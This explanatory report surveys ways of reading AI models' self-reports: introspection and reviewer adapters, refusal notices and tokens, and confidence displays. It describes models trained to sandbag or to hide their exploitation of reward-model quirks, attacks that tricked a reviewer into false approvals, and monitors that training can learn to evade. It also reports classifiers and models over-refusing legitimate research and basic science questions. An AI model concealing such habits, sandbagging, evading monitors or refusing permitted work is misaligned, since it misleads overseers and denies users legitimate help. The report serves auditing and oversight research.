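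Other researchers had trained a model to exploit 52 invented preferences of a reward model and to conceal that it was doing so. In reply to 100 general questions, it revealed 16 of these habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It never stated the goal that connected them, which was to earn high scores from the reward model, perhaps partly because the adapter had learned to describe one habit per model. The sandbagging confessions also described conduct but left out its purpose.

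### Reports of behavior that is not there

The adapter can also make a model report habits it does not have. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models that the AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of the two models' responses claimed some kind of sandbagging, as did 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that had not been trained to sandbag.

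If one model in ten were a sandbagger and these rates held, a single claim of sandbagging would be correct about 19% of the time. Asking each model many questions and comparing how often each one claims sandbagging would be more informative, but two sandbagging models are too few to show how reliable the difference is. Shenoy and colleagues add that they had no harmless model of this size as a control, and that the two models may share some feature unrelated to sandbagging with the sandbagging copies used in training.

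The reports also call for caution because they seem to combine information from the model with expectations about what kind of habit is likely. A typical response was that the model would answer questions on current events incorrectly unless the user included a password. Password rules like this came from the adapter's training copies, not from the two models under test. The mix of training copies also affected how often the adapter found real problems. In one comparison, an average of 40.5% of responses described AuditBench models correctly, but only 25.6% did when the training included copies that played harmless roles.

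The model probably already had the information. In a 14-billion-weight model, a minimal adapter confined to one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, so a small change was enough for the model to put much of the information into words. The method is weaker for habits that the original model had before the researchers made any copies. For two such habits, the rate of correct reports was 8% and 10%, compared with 22% and 26% when the habit was added later. This limitation matters to a developer who wants to audit a new model rather than altered versions of a known one.

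### A reviewer that is off while the model answers

Confessions describe a particular answer, while introspection adapters mostly describe general habits. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) used an adapter to review individual answers. The adapter is off while the model responds to the user. Software then switches it on and adds an instruction to look for a certain kind of problem. The model writes a review that ends in "PASS" or "FAIL", and the software removes the review before the conversation continues so that it cannot affect later answers.

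To create training examples, a stronger model wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged misconduct, for instance by telling the model not to upset someone who had submitted an essay for criticism. The stronger model saw which instructions had produced each response and wrote the review accordingly. A reader of the response alone would not have this information.

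The main test used a version of the model with the invented reward-model preferences. Half of the answers under review exploited one of those preferences.

| Reviewer | Biased answers detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, no adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Adapter on for the whole text during review | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Adapter on only after the answer | 78.0% | 91.5% |

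The comparison with ordinary Llama gives the adapter an advantage, because ordinary Llama had no training in writing such reviews. The content of the reviews is stronger evidence. Some stated that the model had mentioned a country's population because its reward model favored this. None of the adapter's training examples contained the invented preferences, so the reviews drew on something the model had learned earlier. Unlike the introspection adapter's reports, they also named the reward model as the reason for the behavior. A suitable adapter and question can evidently reveal the reason for a habit as well as the habit itself.

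Whether the reviews describe what happened inside the model as it wrote the answer is less clear. In the most accurate version, the software processes the whole conversation again with the adapter on, which changes the hidden states. The design that keeps the original hidden states did worse. When trained on the altered model's own responses, it detected 96.6% of biased answers but passed only 78.0% of clean ones. The most accurate version may therefore rely on the text of the answer and learned patterns in the model's behavior, rather than on information about how the model produced the answer.

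Dietz and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from clues in the text. They trained Gemma-3-12B to review its own responses, then swapped the instructions above the responses so that they no longer matched. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. When they trained Gemma on a different model's responses, where it could have no self-knowledge, the same swap lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning. The estimate is rough, since the two sets of responses may also differ in other ways.

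In Qwen3-14B, the adapter was right 93.9% of the time on familiar topics and 90.6% on new ones, compared with 88.2% and 81.0% for a linear probe making the same kind of judgment. However, the adapter detected invented statistics very poorly unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may produce a false figure without any internal sign that it is false. Confessions face the same obstacle with honest mistakes, so using separate weights does not remove it.

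### Shared or separate weights

With confessions and the method in *Spilling the Beans*, the same weights produce the report and the ordinary answers, so training the report can change the answers. Li and colleagues openly accepted this drawback, because teaching their model to admit errors meant first training it to give false answers. An adapter that is switched off during ordinary answers avoids the problem, because developers can make its reviews as suspicious as they like without changing the answers users receive.

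Using the same weights for the answer and the confession may help because, while writing the confession, the model can use attention to read the hidden states from its answer, including information that never appeared in the text. Barak and colleagues do not yet know how much this helps, and they propose comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's. The results from Dietz and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since their reviewer did better without the original hidden states.

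Separate weights also do not protect the reviewer from the text it reads. In 30 attempts to make the main model produce harmful content, the reviewer never approved the result. When the attacker targeted the reviewer itself, getting a false "PASS" took about four attempts on average. A one-line warning in the review instruction stopped 50 further attempts against Qwen3-32B, but no such warning helped Gemma-3-27B.

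Switching off the adapter also does not protect its reports from changes in the main model. Encouragingly, introspection adapters did work on models trained to deny their behavior, but that training had targeted ordinary replies, not the adapter's reports. If developers penalized the main model whenever the adapter reported a fault, training could favor answers and hidden states that the adapter fails to recognize, just as training against a probe can favor states that the probe misses.

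## Does the reason given for a refusal match its cause?

A model that refuses a request often gives a reason unprompted. A reader has to know which system gave the reason before judging it. A refusal notice can be text the model wrote, a token or field that marks that text as a refusal, or a message from a separate classifier that stopped the model.

### Which system refused?

In Anthropic's current interface, a classifier can stop a request before Claude writes anything. The developer then receives an empty response with the stop reason "refusal" and, usually, a category and a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning, and other areas of the usage policy.

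Claude's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, while the category and explanation that accompany a refusal stop reason come from a safety classifier. A developer can easily mistake them for Claude's reasons, because Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* first defines this stop reason as "Claude declined to respond" and only later attributes it to safety classifiers.

The explanation also gives little information about the classifier. It names a policy area but not the part of the request that caused the problem, and Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger four of the five categories. When a refusal fits no named category, both fields are empty. The cause can also lie partly outside the request, because Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capabilities. One Claude model may therefore answer a request that the classifier blocked on another.

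A refusal category can be too broad to explain why a particular question was refused. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on five of eight sets of medical questions, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. In two sets, the refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as physiology and how drugs act on receptors. In a set of rare-disease cases, nearly all the questions about inborn metabolic disorders were refused, while questions about adult autoimmune disease were answered much more often. The researchers found no pattern in a fourth set and concluded that the cause was more fine-grained than anything they could measure. A label like "bio" would fit almost all of these questions, whether or not they were answered.

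Developers using OpenAI's interface can require a response to follow a fixed format, such as a list of dates. An apology does not fit that format, so OpenAI puts it in a separate field called "refusal". OpenAI's current reference describes the field's contents as the model's explanation and provides no category. The guide is less clear about who refuses. Its text attributes the refusal to the model, but a comment in its example code attributes it to "the OpenAI safety system".

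The "refusal" field may not contain a reason. In a developer's test reported in the forum thread *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a GPT-4o model filled the field with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." Without a required format, a related model put its apology in the ordinary text and left the field empty. Those tests used older models, but OpenAI's current guide still presents the field as a feature of fixed-format responses.

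| Notice | Who decided | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's own refusal | The model | Ordinary text |
| Anthropic's "refusal" stop reason | A classifier | A category and an explanation, or neither |
| OpenAI's "refusal" field | The model, according to the reference | The model's text, with no category |
| OpenAI's content filter | A filter | "content_filter" as the reason for an incomplete response |
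| OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards | Automated monitoring | The error code "cyber_policy" |

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* acknowledges that the checks may flag legitimate security research. OpenAI's safety alerts include a field named "reason", which OpenAI defines as a "customer-safe description" derived from the type of error. The field therefore restates the error code in wording meant for customers.

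A model's own refusal can also depend on something the user never sees. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The model could then answer one user's question but refuse the same question from a flagged user. If the refusal mentioned only the danger of the question, it would leave out the flag, without which the model would have answered.

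### A token that reports a refusal and causes it

A model can also mark its own refusals with a reserved token. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) added a "refuse" token to the start of every refusal in the training data and a "respond" token to the start of every other response. Llama-3 8B learned from these examples to produce one of the two tokens first and then refuse or respond accordingly.

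When someone uses the model, software reads the probability of the refuse token straight after the prompt and inserts the token if

p(refuse | prompt) > T

The operator chooses the threshold T, and can lower it to get more refusals or raise it to get fewer, without retraining the model. In one example, the model was asked when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, it received the refuse token and explained that H. G. Wells wrote the book. With a high threshold, it received the respond token and wrote that Orwell had published the book in 1952.

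The model's calculation was the same in both cases until the software chose the token. Before that, the probability was a report on how strongly the model leaned toward refusing. Once the token was in the text, the model read it while writing everything that followed, so the token helped cause the refusal or the false answer.

Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refuse tokens, one for each kind of problem:

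- Humanizing: the request treats the model as a person, for instance by asking for its feelings.
- Indeterminate: the question has no definite answer.
- Incomplete: the request is missing information or makes no sense.
- Safety: the answer could cause harm.
- Unsupported: the model lacks the necessary tools or data.

This version lets an operator adjust one kind of refusal at a time. With T set to 0.1 for the humanizing and indeterminate tokens, refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% for humanizing requests and from 85.6% to 93.6% for indeterminate ones. Refusals of similar but acceptable requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

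To test whether the categories worked separately, the researchers blocked one token at a time. For four of the categories, this reduced refusals of that kind and had little effect on the others. Blocking the humanizing token had much less effect, because the model often gave those requests another category's token. A model could refuse a request for stock tips, for example, because it has no current prices, cannot see the user's portfolio or should not give financial advice. A single category token can indicate only one of these reasons, and the model may still refuse for another when that token is blocked.

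The token shapes the text after it, so agreement between the token and the stated reason is weak evidence that the reason is faithful. If software forced the safety token onto a request to summarize a missing document, the model would probably write about safety. The token would then match the explanation, even though the real problem was the missing document. The token's meaning also depends on how people sorted the training examples. A high probability for "safety" means that a request resembles the ones they put in that category, but it doesn't identify which feature of the request raised the probability.

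The token does not fully control the refusal either. With the single refuse token, a judge model compared each token with the reply that followed:

| First token | Reply refused | Reply answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,019 | 29 |
| Respond | 46 | 277 |

About 14% of the replies that began with the respond token were refusals. Another 29 replies began with the refuse token but did not refuse, and many of these were answers with a disclaimer. For example, when asked for its opinion on climate change, the model wrote that it had no opinions and then offered to summarize the science.

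### Predicting a refusal without explaining it

A model that knows why it refuses should at least be able to predict when it will refuse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested this with 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. The model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation that did not include the prediction, and an automated classifier recorded whether it refused.

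The table shows how often the predictions were right, with the requests grouped by how often the model actually refused them.

| Model | All requests | 0–20% refused | 20–40% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

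Llama scored low mainly because it predicted that it would refuse requests that it then answered. All four models were less accurate near the boundary, where they refused some wordings of a request but not others.

Part of that drop follows from the design. Each request had three wordings, and it counted as near the boundary if the model refused one or two of them. A model that made the same prediction for all three could be right about two at most, or 67%. GPT-5.2 scored about that. The two Claude models scored higher, so they seem to have picked up on some of the differences between the wordings.

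GPT-5.2 gave its top confidence rating to 87% of all its predictions and 80% of its wrong ones. It was right on 89.8% of its top-rated predictions, compared with 88.9% overall, so the rating barely distinguished right predictions from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 98.3% of its top-rated predictions and, by subtraction, on only about 80% of the rest.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, in which a model declines one thing and offers another. Counting only full refusals lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 88.9% to 56.8%.

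Even if a model predicted its refusals perfectly, that would not show that it knows the reasons for them. It could learn that requests about hate speech usually end in refusal and predict correctly from the topic alone. Gondil asked the models whether they would refuse and how harmful each request was, but not why they would refuse. The study also did not test whether one model could predict another's refusals equally well. Such a result would show that the task requires no self-knowledge.

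### The reasons that models write

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. In 77% of cases, the model replied without doing what the user had asked. The researchers sorted these replies by the reason given. A model gave an ethical reason if it cited harm, illegality or wrongdoing, a policy reason if it cited its own rules, and a capacity reason if it claimed to be unable to help. If the model gave no reason, the reply was a bare refusal.

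| Stated reason | All models |
|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% |
| None | 23% |
| Policy | 6% |
| Capacity | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. The labels seem reliable. Two people agreed on the reason in every reply they both checked, and the judge model that labeled the full set matched them on 72 of 77 replies.

These figures measure how refusals are worded, so they can't show that Claude Opus 4.6 refuses for ethical reasons and GPT-4o does not. Developers train models both to refuse and to explain refusals in a certain style. When GPT-4o refuses without giving a reason, the refusal may come from the same kind of internal process as Claude's, but it includes no claim about the cause that could be false.

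Developers' policies help to shape these refusals through training, yet only 6% of the stated reasons mention rules or policies. The ethical reasons could still be true, because training may have taught the model to respond to signs of harm. In that case, harm is the immediate cause of the refusal and the policy is one of the earlier causes. But a model that reacts to familiar topics and routinely adds a moral sentence could write the same reply.

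Models rarely refuse harmful requests by saying they are unable to help, but this reason is easier to check than others because researchers can test whether the model has the ability it denies. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that withheld analysis on topics sensitive for its provider. On other topics, the same model routinely made the same kinds of comparison and speculation without claiming to need privileged sources. This is evidence against a simple lack of ability, although the model may have had less information about the sensitive topics.

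### When the opening sentence decides

In reasoning models, the chain of thought may cause refusals, and researchers can change it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, they sampled five chains of reasoning and then five replies from each chain. Replies that shared a chain varied much less than replies that shared only the request, so whether a model refused was not always settled before it began to reason.

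The researchers then looked for the point where the outcome became fixed. They chose requests whose outcome depended strongly on the reasoning, kept the first sentence of a chain of reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and had the model finish ten times from each point. In a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first few sentences fixed the outcome in most of these cases, and often the first sentence was enough.

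One request was for lessons in identity theft. When the reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the model complied in nearly all 15 attempts, with an average score of 0.98 out of 1. When it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the average score was 0.00. The same sentences had similar effects in a second model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Perhaps the first opening presents the crime as a problem to solve, while the second presents it as a request to judge.

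Suppose a model refuses a request for help with identity theft one time and complies with the same request another time, and it explains the refusal by saying that identity theft is illegal. That reason might correctly explain why the model refuses this request more often than a request for a recipe. It could not explain why the model refused one time and complied the other, because identity theft was illegal both times.

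This doesn't apply to every refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests with unstable outcomes, and many other requests always led to a refusal. In GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome also took shape more gradually. When a user asked how to equip a fentanyl laboratory, that model's reasoning cited a policy on illicit behavior. The reasoning may therefore be a better guide to the cause than the final reply, but the experiment showed only that the reasoning affects the outcome, not that the stated reasons are the true ones.

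### Changing the reason from inside the model

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for refusal categories in hidden states and found a different direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including four of the kinds that had their own refuse tokens. Adding any of these directions to the hidden states had a similar effect on how often the model refused, but the model gave different reasons. The humanizing direction led it to stress that it was not human, while other directions led to moral judgments, warnings about danger or claims that the task was impossible.

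Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this effect on refusals that were already happening. They used ten requests about Gemma-2-9B itself, such as "Reveal the full text of your safety guidelines". The model normally refused by describing itself as an AI assistant. The researchers then added the direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary ones and counted words about harm and illegality:

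| Change to the hidden state | Harm-related words per 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 2.55 |
| Harm direction, full strength | 10.37 |
| Random directions of matching sizes | 1.13–2.16 |

The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it now wrote that it would not help with anything harmful or illegal. The reverse experiment took harmful requests and added the direction for questions about the model. This had a much smaller effect, raising the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

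It is unclear whether the new reason is unfaithful. After the change, the hidden state contains two possible causes of the refusal, the original one and the direction that the researchers added, and the stated reason matches the added one. To find out which caused the refusal, the researchers would have to remove the original cause and see whether the model still refused. The added direction might also make words like "illegal" more likely without making the model treat the request as harmful.

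In another experiment, where the cause of refusal was clearer, Khindkar and Povarova gave the model 50 harmless questions and activated features of its hidden state that are linked to harmful requests. The model refused eight of the questions, while activating random features caused no refusals in 150 attempts. In one refusal, it described learning Spanish as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". That reason was absurd, but it matched the change made to the hidden state. A stated reason can therefore be false about the request and still reflect the internal cause, at least when that cause is strong and artificial.

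### The test that is missing

No published study appears to have changed the cause of a refusal in the request itself and checked whether the stated reason changed too. Yamaguchi and colleagues came close by changing a cause in the model's reasoning, but they scored only how far the final reply complied.

To test whether a model's stated reason for refusing matches the cause, researchers could start with a request it might refuse for two reasons, such as a question about which shares to buy today. The model may lack current prices, and its training may discourage personal financial advice. Researchers would write one version with both problems, one with each problem alone and one with neither, then send each version many times. Suppose the model refused 90% of requests with both problems, 85% of those that only asked for advice, and 10% of those that only needed current prices. The request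 for advice would then be the main cause. If the model said it refused the original request because it had no current prices, that explanation would be unfaithful, even though the model did lack them.

A stricter version of the test would use a cause that nobody could guess from the request. Researchers could train a model to refuse any question that mentions a certain invented company, using only refusals that give no reason, and then ask it why it refused. A second model would guess the reason from the same questions and refusals, to show how much can be inferred from the text alone. If the first model named the company more often than the second did, its explanation would draw on information about itself. Collecting a category token and a probe reading along with the written reason would show which of the three matches the cause most closely.

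## Who can read each channel, and do they read it correctly?

To compare a refusal's category token, its probe reading and its written reason, a researcher needs access that few people have. Someone using a chatbot sees only the finished text. A developer whose program sends requests through a text interface can also repeat a question many times, and can sometimes get token probabilities. The company that runs the model can record everything the model computes. An outside auditor starts with the same access as a developer, and anything more depends on what the company agrees to. For a model whose weights are not public, access looks like this:

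| Channel | Person in a chat | Developer | Company | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample agreement | By asking repeatedly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token probabilities | No | For some models | Yes | As a developer, or more by agreement |
| Reserved tokens | If the company shows them | If the company passes them on | Yes | By agreement |
| Probe or separate head | Only a score the company shows | Only a score the company passes on | Yes | By agreement |
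| Confession | If the company shows it | If the company passes it on | Yes | By agreement |
| Adapter | Only text the company shows | Only text the company passes on | Yes | By agreement |

Anyone can ask a model whether it followed its instructions, but only the company that trained it knows whether training rewarded an honest answer. The company also decides which status fields to send, such as the refusal categories described earlier. With an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can compute every readout, which is why most of the probe studies used Qwen, Llama or Gemma.

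### Which providers return token probabilities

Interfaces usually return token probabilities as logarithms, called logprobs. A logprob of −0.105 is a probability of 0.90. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so developers cannot get token probabilities from either model.

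Google added logprobs to Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers, in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. A developer later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to two preview models had started failing that day. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum whether the missing logprobs were a bug. The reply, which gave no reason, was that the change was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs.

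| Models | Token probabilities for developers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently, with reasoning turned off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |
| Gemini 3 series | No |
| Claude | No |
| Open-weight models | Yes, from some hosts or on one's own hardware |

The entry for Claude comes from *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*. An example for the last row is EmpirioLabs, a model-hosting company that lists logprobs as a feature of its Gemma 4 service.

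Partial support for token probabilities limits what a developer can calculate. Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that GPT-5.1 returned up to five candidate tokens for each position, while GPT-5.2 returned one and produced a server error when asked for more. One candidate is enough to calculate the likelihood of a written answer if the model always picks the most probable token, but the digit expectation needs probabilities for all ten digits. Turning reasoning off to get the probabilities also changes the answer, so the score may not apply to the answer the model would give after reasoning.

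Text interfaces do not provide hidden states, so a developer cannot run a probe through them. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* shows how much information this can cost. Its researchers measured the ECE of Qwen3-14B's written confidence and of a probe on the same responses to four sets of factual questions:

| Questions | ECE, written | ECE, probe | Responses with a usable written number |
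|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.015 | 98.0% |
| EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.014 | 90.3% |
| NQ-open | 0.436 | 0.078 | 72.3% |
| SimpleQA | 0.661 | 0.075 | 84.9% |

The probe had the advantage of training on marked TriviaQA answers. Its average ECE on the other three datasets was 0.056. A company can train the model to write the probe's scores, as described earlier, which gives readers most of this calibration in ordinary text without access to the hidden states.

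### What people think "85% confident" means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight people aged 16 to 29 designs for a chatbot that displays its confidence. All of them wanted this information, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. They variously took it as the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

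In a survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had no indicator. The others had one of the following:

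- a label for high or low confidence
- a more prominent bubble with the same information
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and answers marked low confidence averaged 3.62, still above the midpoint of 3. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and neither had much effect.

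The format mattered even less. People trusted the chatbot most with the plain label and least with the percentage, but the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. Most interviewees had preferred percentages, so asking people which format they like is a poor way to predict how they will respond to it.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust depended overwhelmingly on that, and the format no longer had a detectable effect. On average, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer cautious indicators, but trust may have fallen more after high-confidence indicators simply because it started higher.

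The experiment's indicator showed high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the experiment does not show whether a well-calibrated indicator would help people make better decisions.

### One score, a graph or shaded words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested displays based on a model's actual outputs. They gave 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine, eight difficult medical questions each, with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw only the answers. The rest also saw one of three displays: a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer, a graph showing its stated uncertainty about each step of the argument, or red shading on words with low token probabilities. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

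| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Graph of steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance. Shading made people about 6 percentage points more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong, so it increased their trust but not their accuracy. People may have taken unshaded words as verified, although a false claim in familiar wording may have little shading.

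People who saw the graph checked less for themselves. Link use fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question, and web searches fell from 0.34 to 0.25. One participant felt no need to verify because the tool had already summarized the key information. The graph also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5.

The displays differed in channel, level of detail and appearance, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the effects. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to reflect how models normally behave. Better-calibrated estimates might have improved people's decisions.

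### Hedges in seven languages

Readers interpret words like "probably" differently, even though such words seem easier to understand than a graph. Terranova and colleagues, who compared four confidence signals in the study described earlier, also asked native speakers of seven languages to interpret a model's hedges. GPT-5 mini wrote answers at four levels of certainty, and seven to ten people per language rated 80 of them. For each answer, they marked the lowest and highest probability of being correct that the wording seemed to convey.

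| Language | Average lowest chance | Average highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| English | 39% | 61% |
| Italian | 47% | 69% |
| Japanese | 34% | 60% |

A typical hedge therefore conveyed a range more than 20 points wide, even to a single reader. For 11% of the answers, including the English answer "I guess d", the readers' ranges fell into groups that did not overlap.

Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher probabilities to low-confidence statements than speakers of most other languages, while Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to high-confidence ones. The statements themselves may explain some of this, because GPT-5 mini wrote a separate set in each language, and its "low confidence" Italian may have expressed more confidence than its "low confidence" Japanese. Disagreement within a language may also be greater than the results show, because the researchers excluded six people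 for ratings such as a minimum below 40% for a highly certain statement. Those people may have understood the wording differently rather than been careless.

A hedge can mislead a reader even if it is faithful to the model's internal state. If a model whose internal confidence is 50% writes "I believe it's B", and the reader takes that to mean 75%, the reader's estimate is 25 points too high. Terranova and colleagues cite *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, a 2025 paper by Steyvers and colleagues, for the risk that people will overestimate a model's confidence even when it hedges.

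### A number for a program, a sentence for a person

Software can act on a numeric confidence report. For example, it can send every answer with a confidence below 0.8 to a person and later count how many answers on each side of that threshold were right. Written numbers offer far fewer usable thresholds than computed scores. Hedges must first be converted to numbers. Terranova and colleagues built a tool that does this by finding the rated expressions most similar to a new one and averaging their ratings. Its estimates differed from people's average ratings by 7.5 points on average, which doesn't include any error in the model's own choice of words.

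Readers cannot tell from a confidence score what the model is unsure about. If a chatbot gives a drug dose with 70% confidence, it might be unsure of the starting dose, the maximum or whether the drug suits the patient. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* makes a similar point about reasoning, that a single score cannot identify one unreliable step among many reliable ones. The "uncertain" marker in that study shows where the doubt arose but not why.

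A model can use a sentence to tell the reader which part of an answer is uncertain and why. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how people handle uncertainty in long answers, counts explanations and cues about what may be unreliable as ways of expressing uncertainty in words. For example, a chatbot could write that the starting dose is standard but that its sources disagree about the maximum. The reader can then ask which sources disagree and look them up.

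But a sentence can also persuade without being true. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, some participants read that "plant experts agree" on watering a snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight, both of which are wrong. Sentences like this, and more doubtful ones, did not indicate whether the answer was right. Yet people who saw either kind with source icons were more satisfied that they had enough information to judge the answer than people who saw the bubble (3.50 against 3.34 out of 5).

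Small changes in wording also affect how much people rely on wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced this reliance more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Asking the model to explain its doubt helps most when the reader can check the explanation elsewhere, because the explanation is also generated text. In the forecasting study described earlier, removing a news article sometimes changed the forecast without causing any unusual change in the written reasoning.

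### Checking a company's readouts from outside

If a company announces that a probe gave an answer a score of 0.95, an outsider has to trust that the company tested that same probe on the same version of the model, with questions the probe had not trained on, and did not train the model against the probe. If the company announces that a month of confessions contained no broken rules, the outsider has to trust that the log is complete and unedited, and that the confessions are accurate. Monitoring by the company also requires trust. OpenAI tells developers that its systems monitor GPT-6 Astra for misalignment and trigger alerts when necessary, but not how much the monitoring misses.

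An auditor could test a probe's accuracy without seeing any hidden states. The auditor would write new questions, keep the correct answers secret, and collect the model's answers and the probe's score for each. If the company claims that 95% of answers scoring above 0.9 are right, 200 such answers should contain about 10 mistakes, give or take 3, and finding 30 would refute the claim. The auditor should send the questions from ordinary accounts and ask for the scores afterward, so that the company cannot give the test special treatment.

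Passing this test would show that the score is useful, but not that it comes from the model's hidden states. A second model reading only the text might do equally well. That would matter to someone relying on the probe to reveal what the model leaves out of its text, though not to someone just deciding which answers to recheck.

To check where the score comes from, the auditor needs access to the weights, perhaps on the company's own computers. Before the test, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of the model and the probe, which is a short code calculated from the files that in practice changes if the files do. The auditor could then confirm that the files match the hash, rerun a random sample of logged conversations and recalculate the scores. The probe scores should be the same apart from rounding, but the confessions may differ because the model samples its text, so the auditor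 would have to compare how often the original and repeated confessions admit a fault.

Matching files do not prove that customers are using the same model. The auditor could send questions through the public interface and use the verified weights to calculate how probable the replies were. Consistently improbable replies would suggest that a different model or different settings had produced them.

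For a confession log, the auditor could keep a list of requests sent from ordinary accounts and ask for the confession to each one. If the company had removed a random 10% of confessions, a sample of 50 requests would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one missing confession. To test accuracy, the auditor could set tasks with rules that software can check, such as a word limit or a ban on web searches, and compare the confessions with an independent record of what the model did. This would measure honesty only about faults the auditor knows how to detect. OpenAI's own researchers ran the published tests of confessions described earlier.
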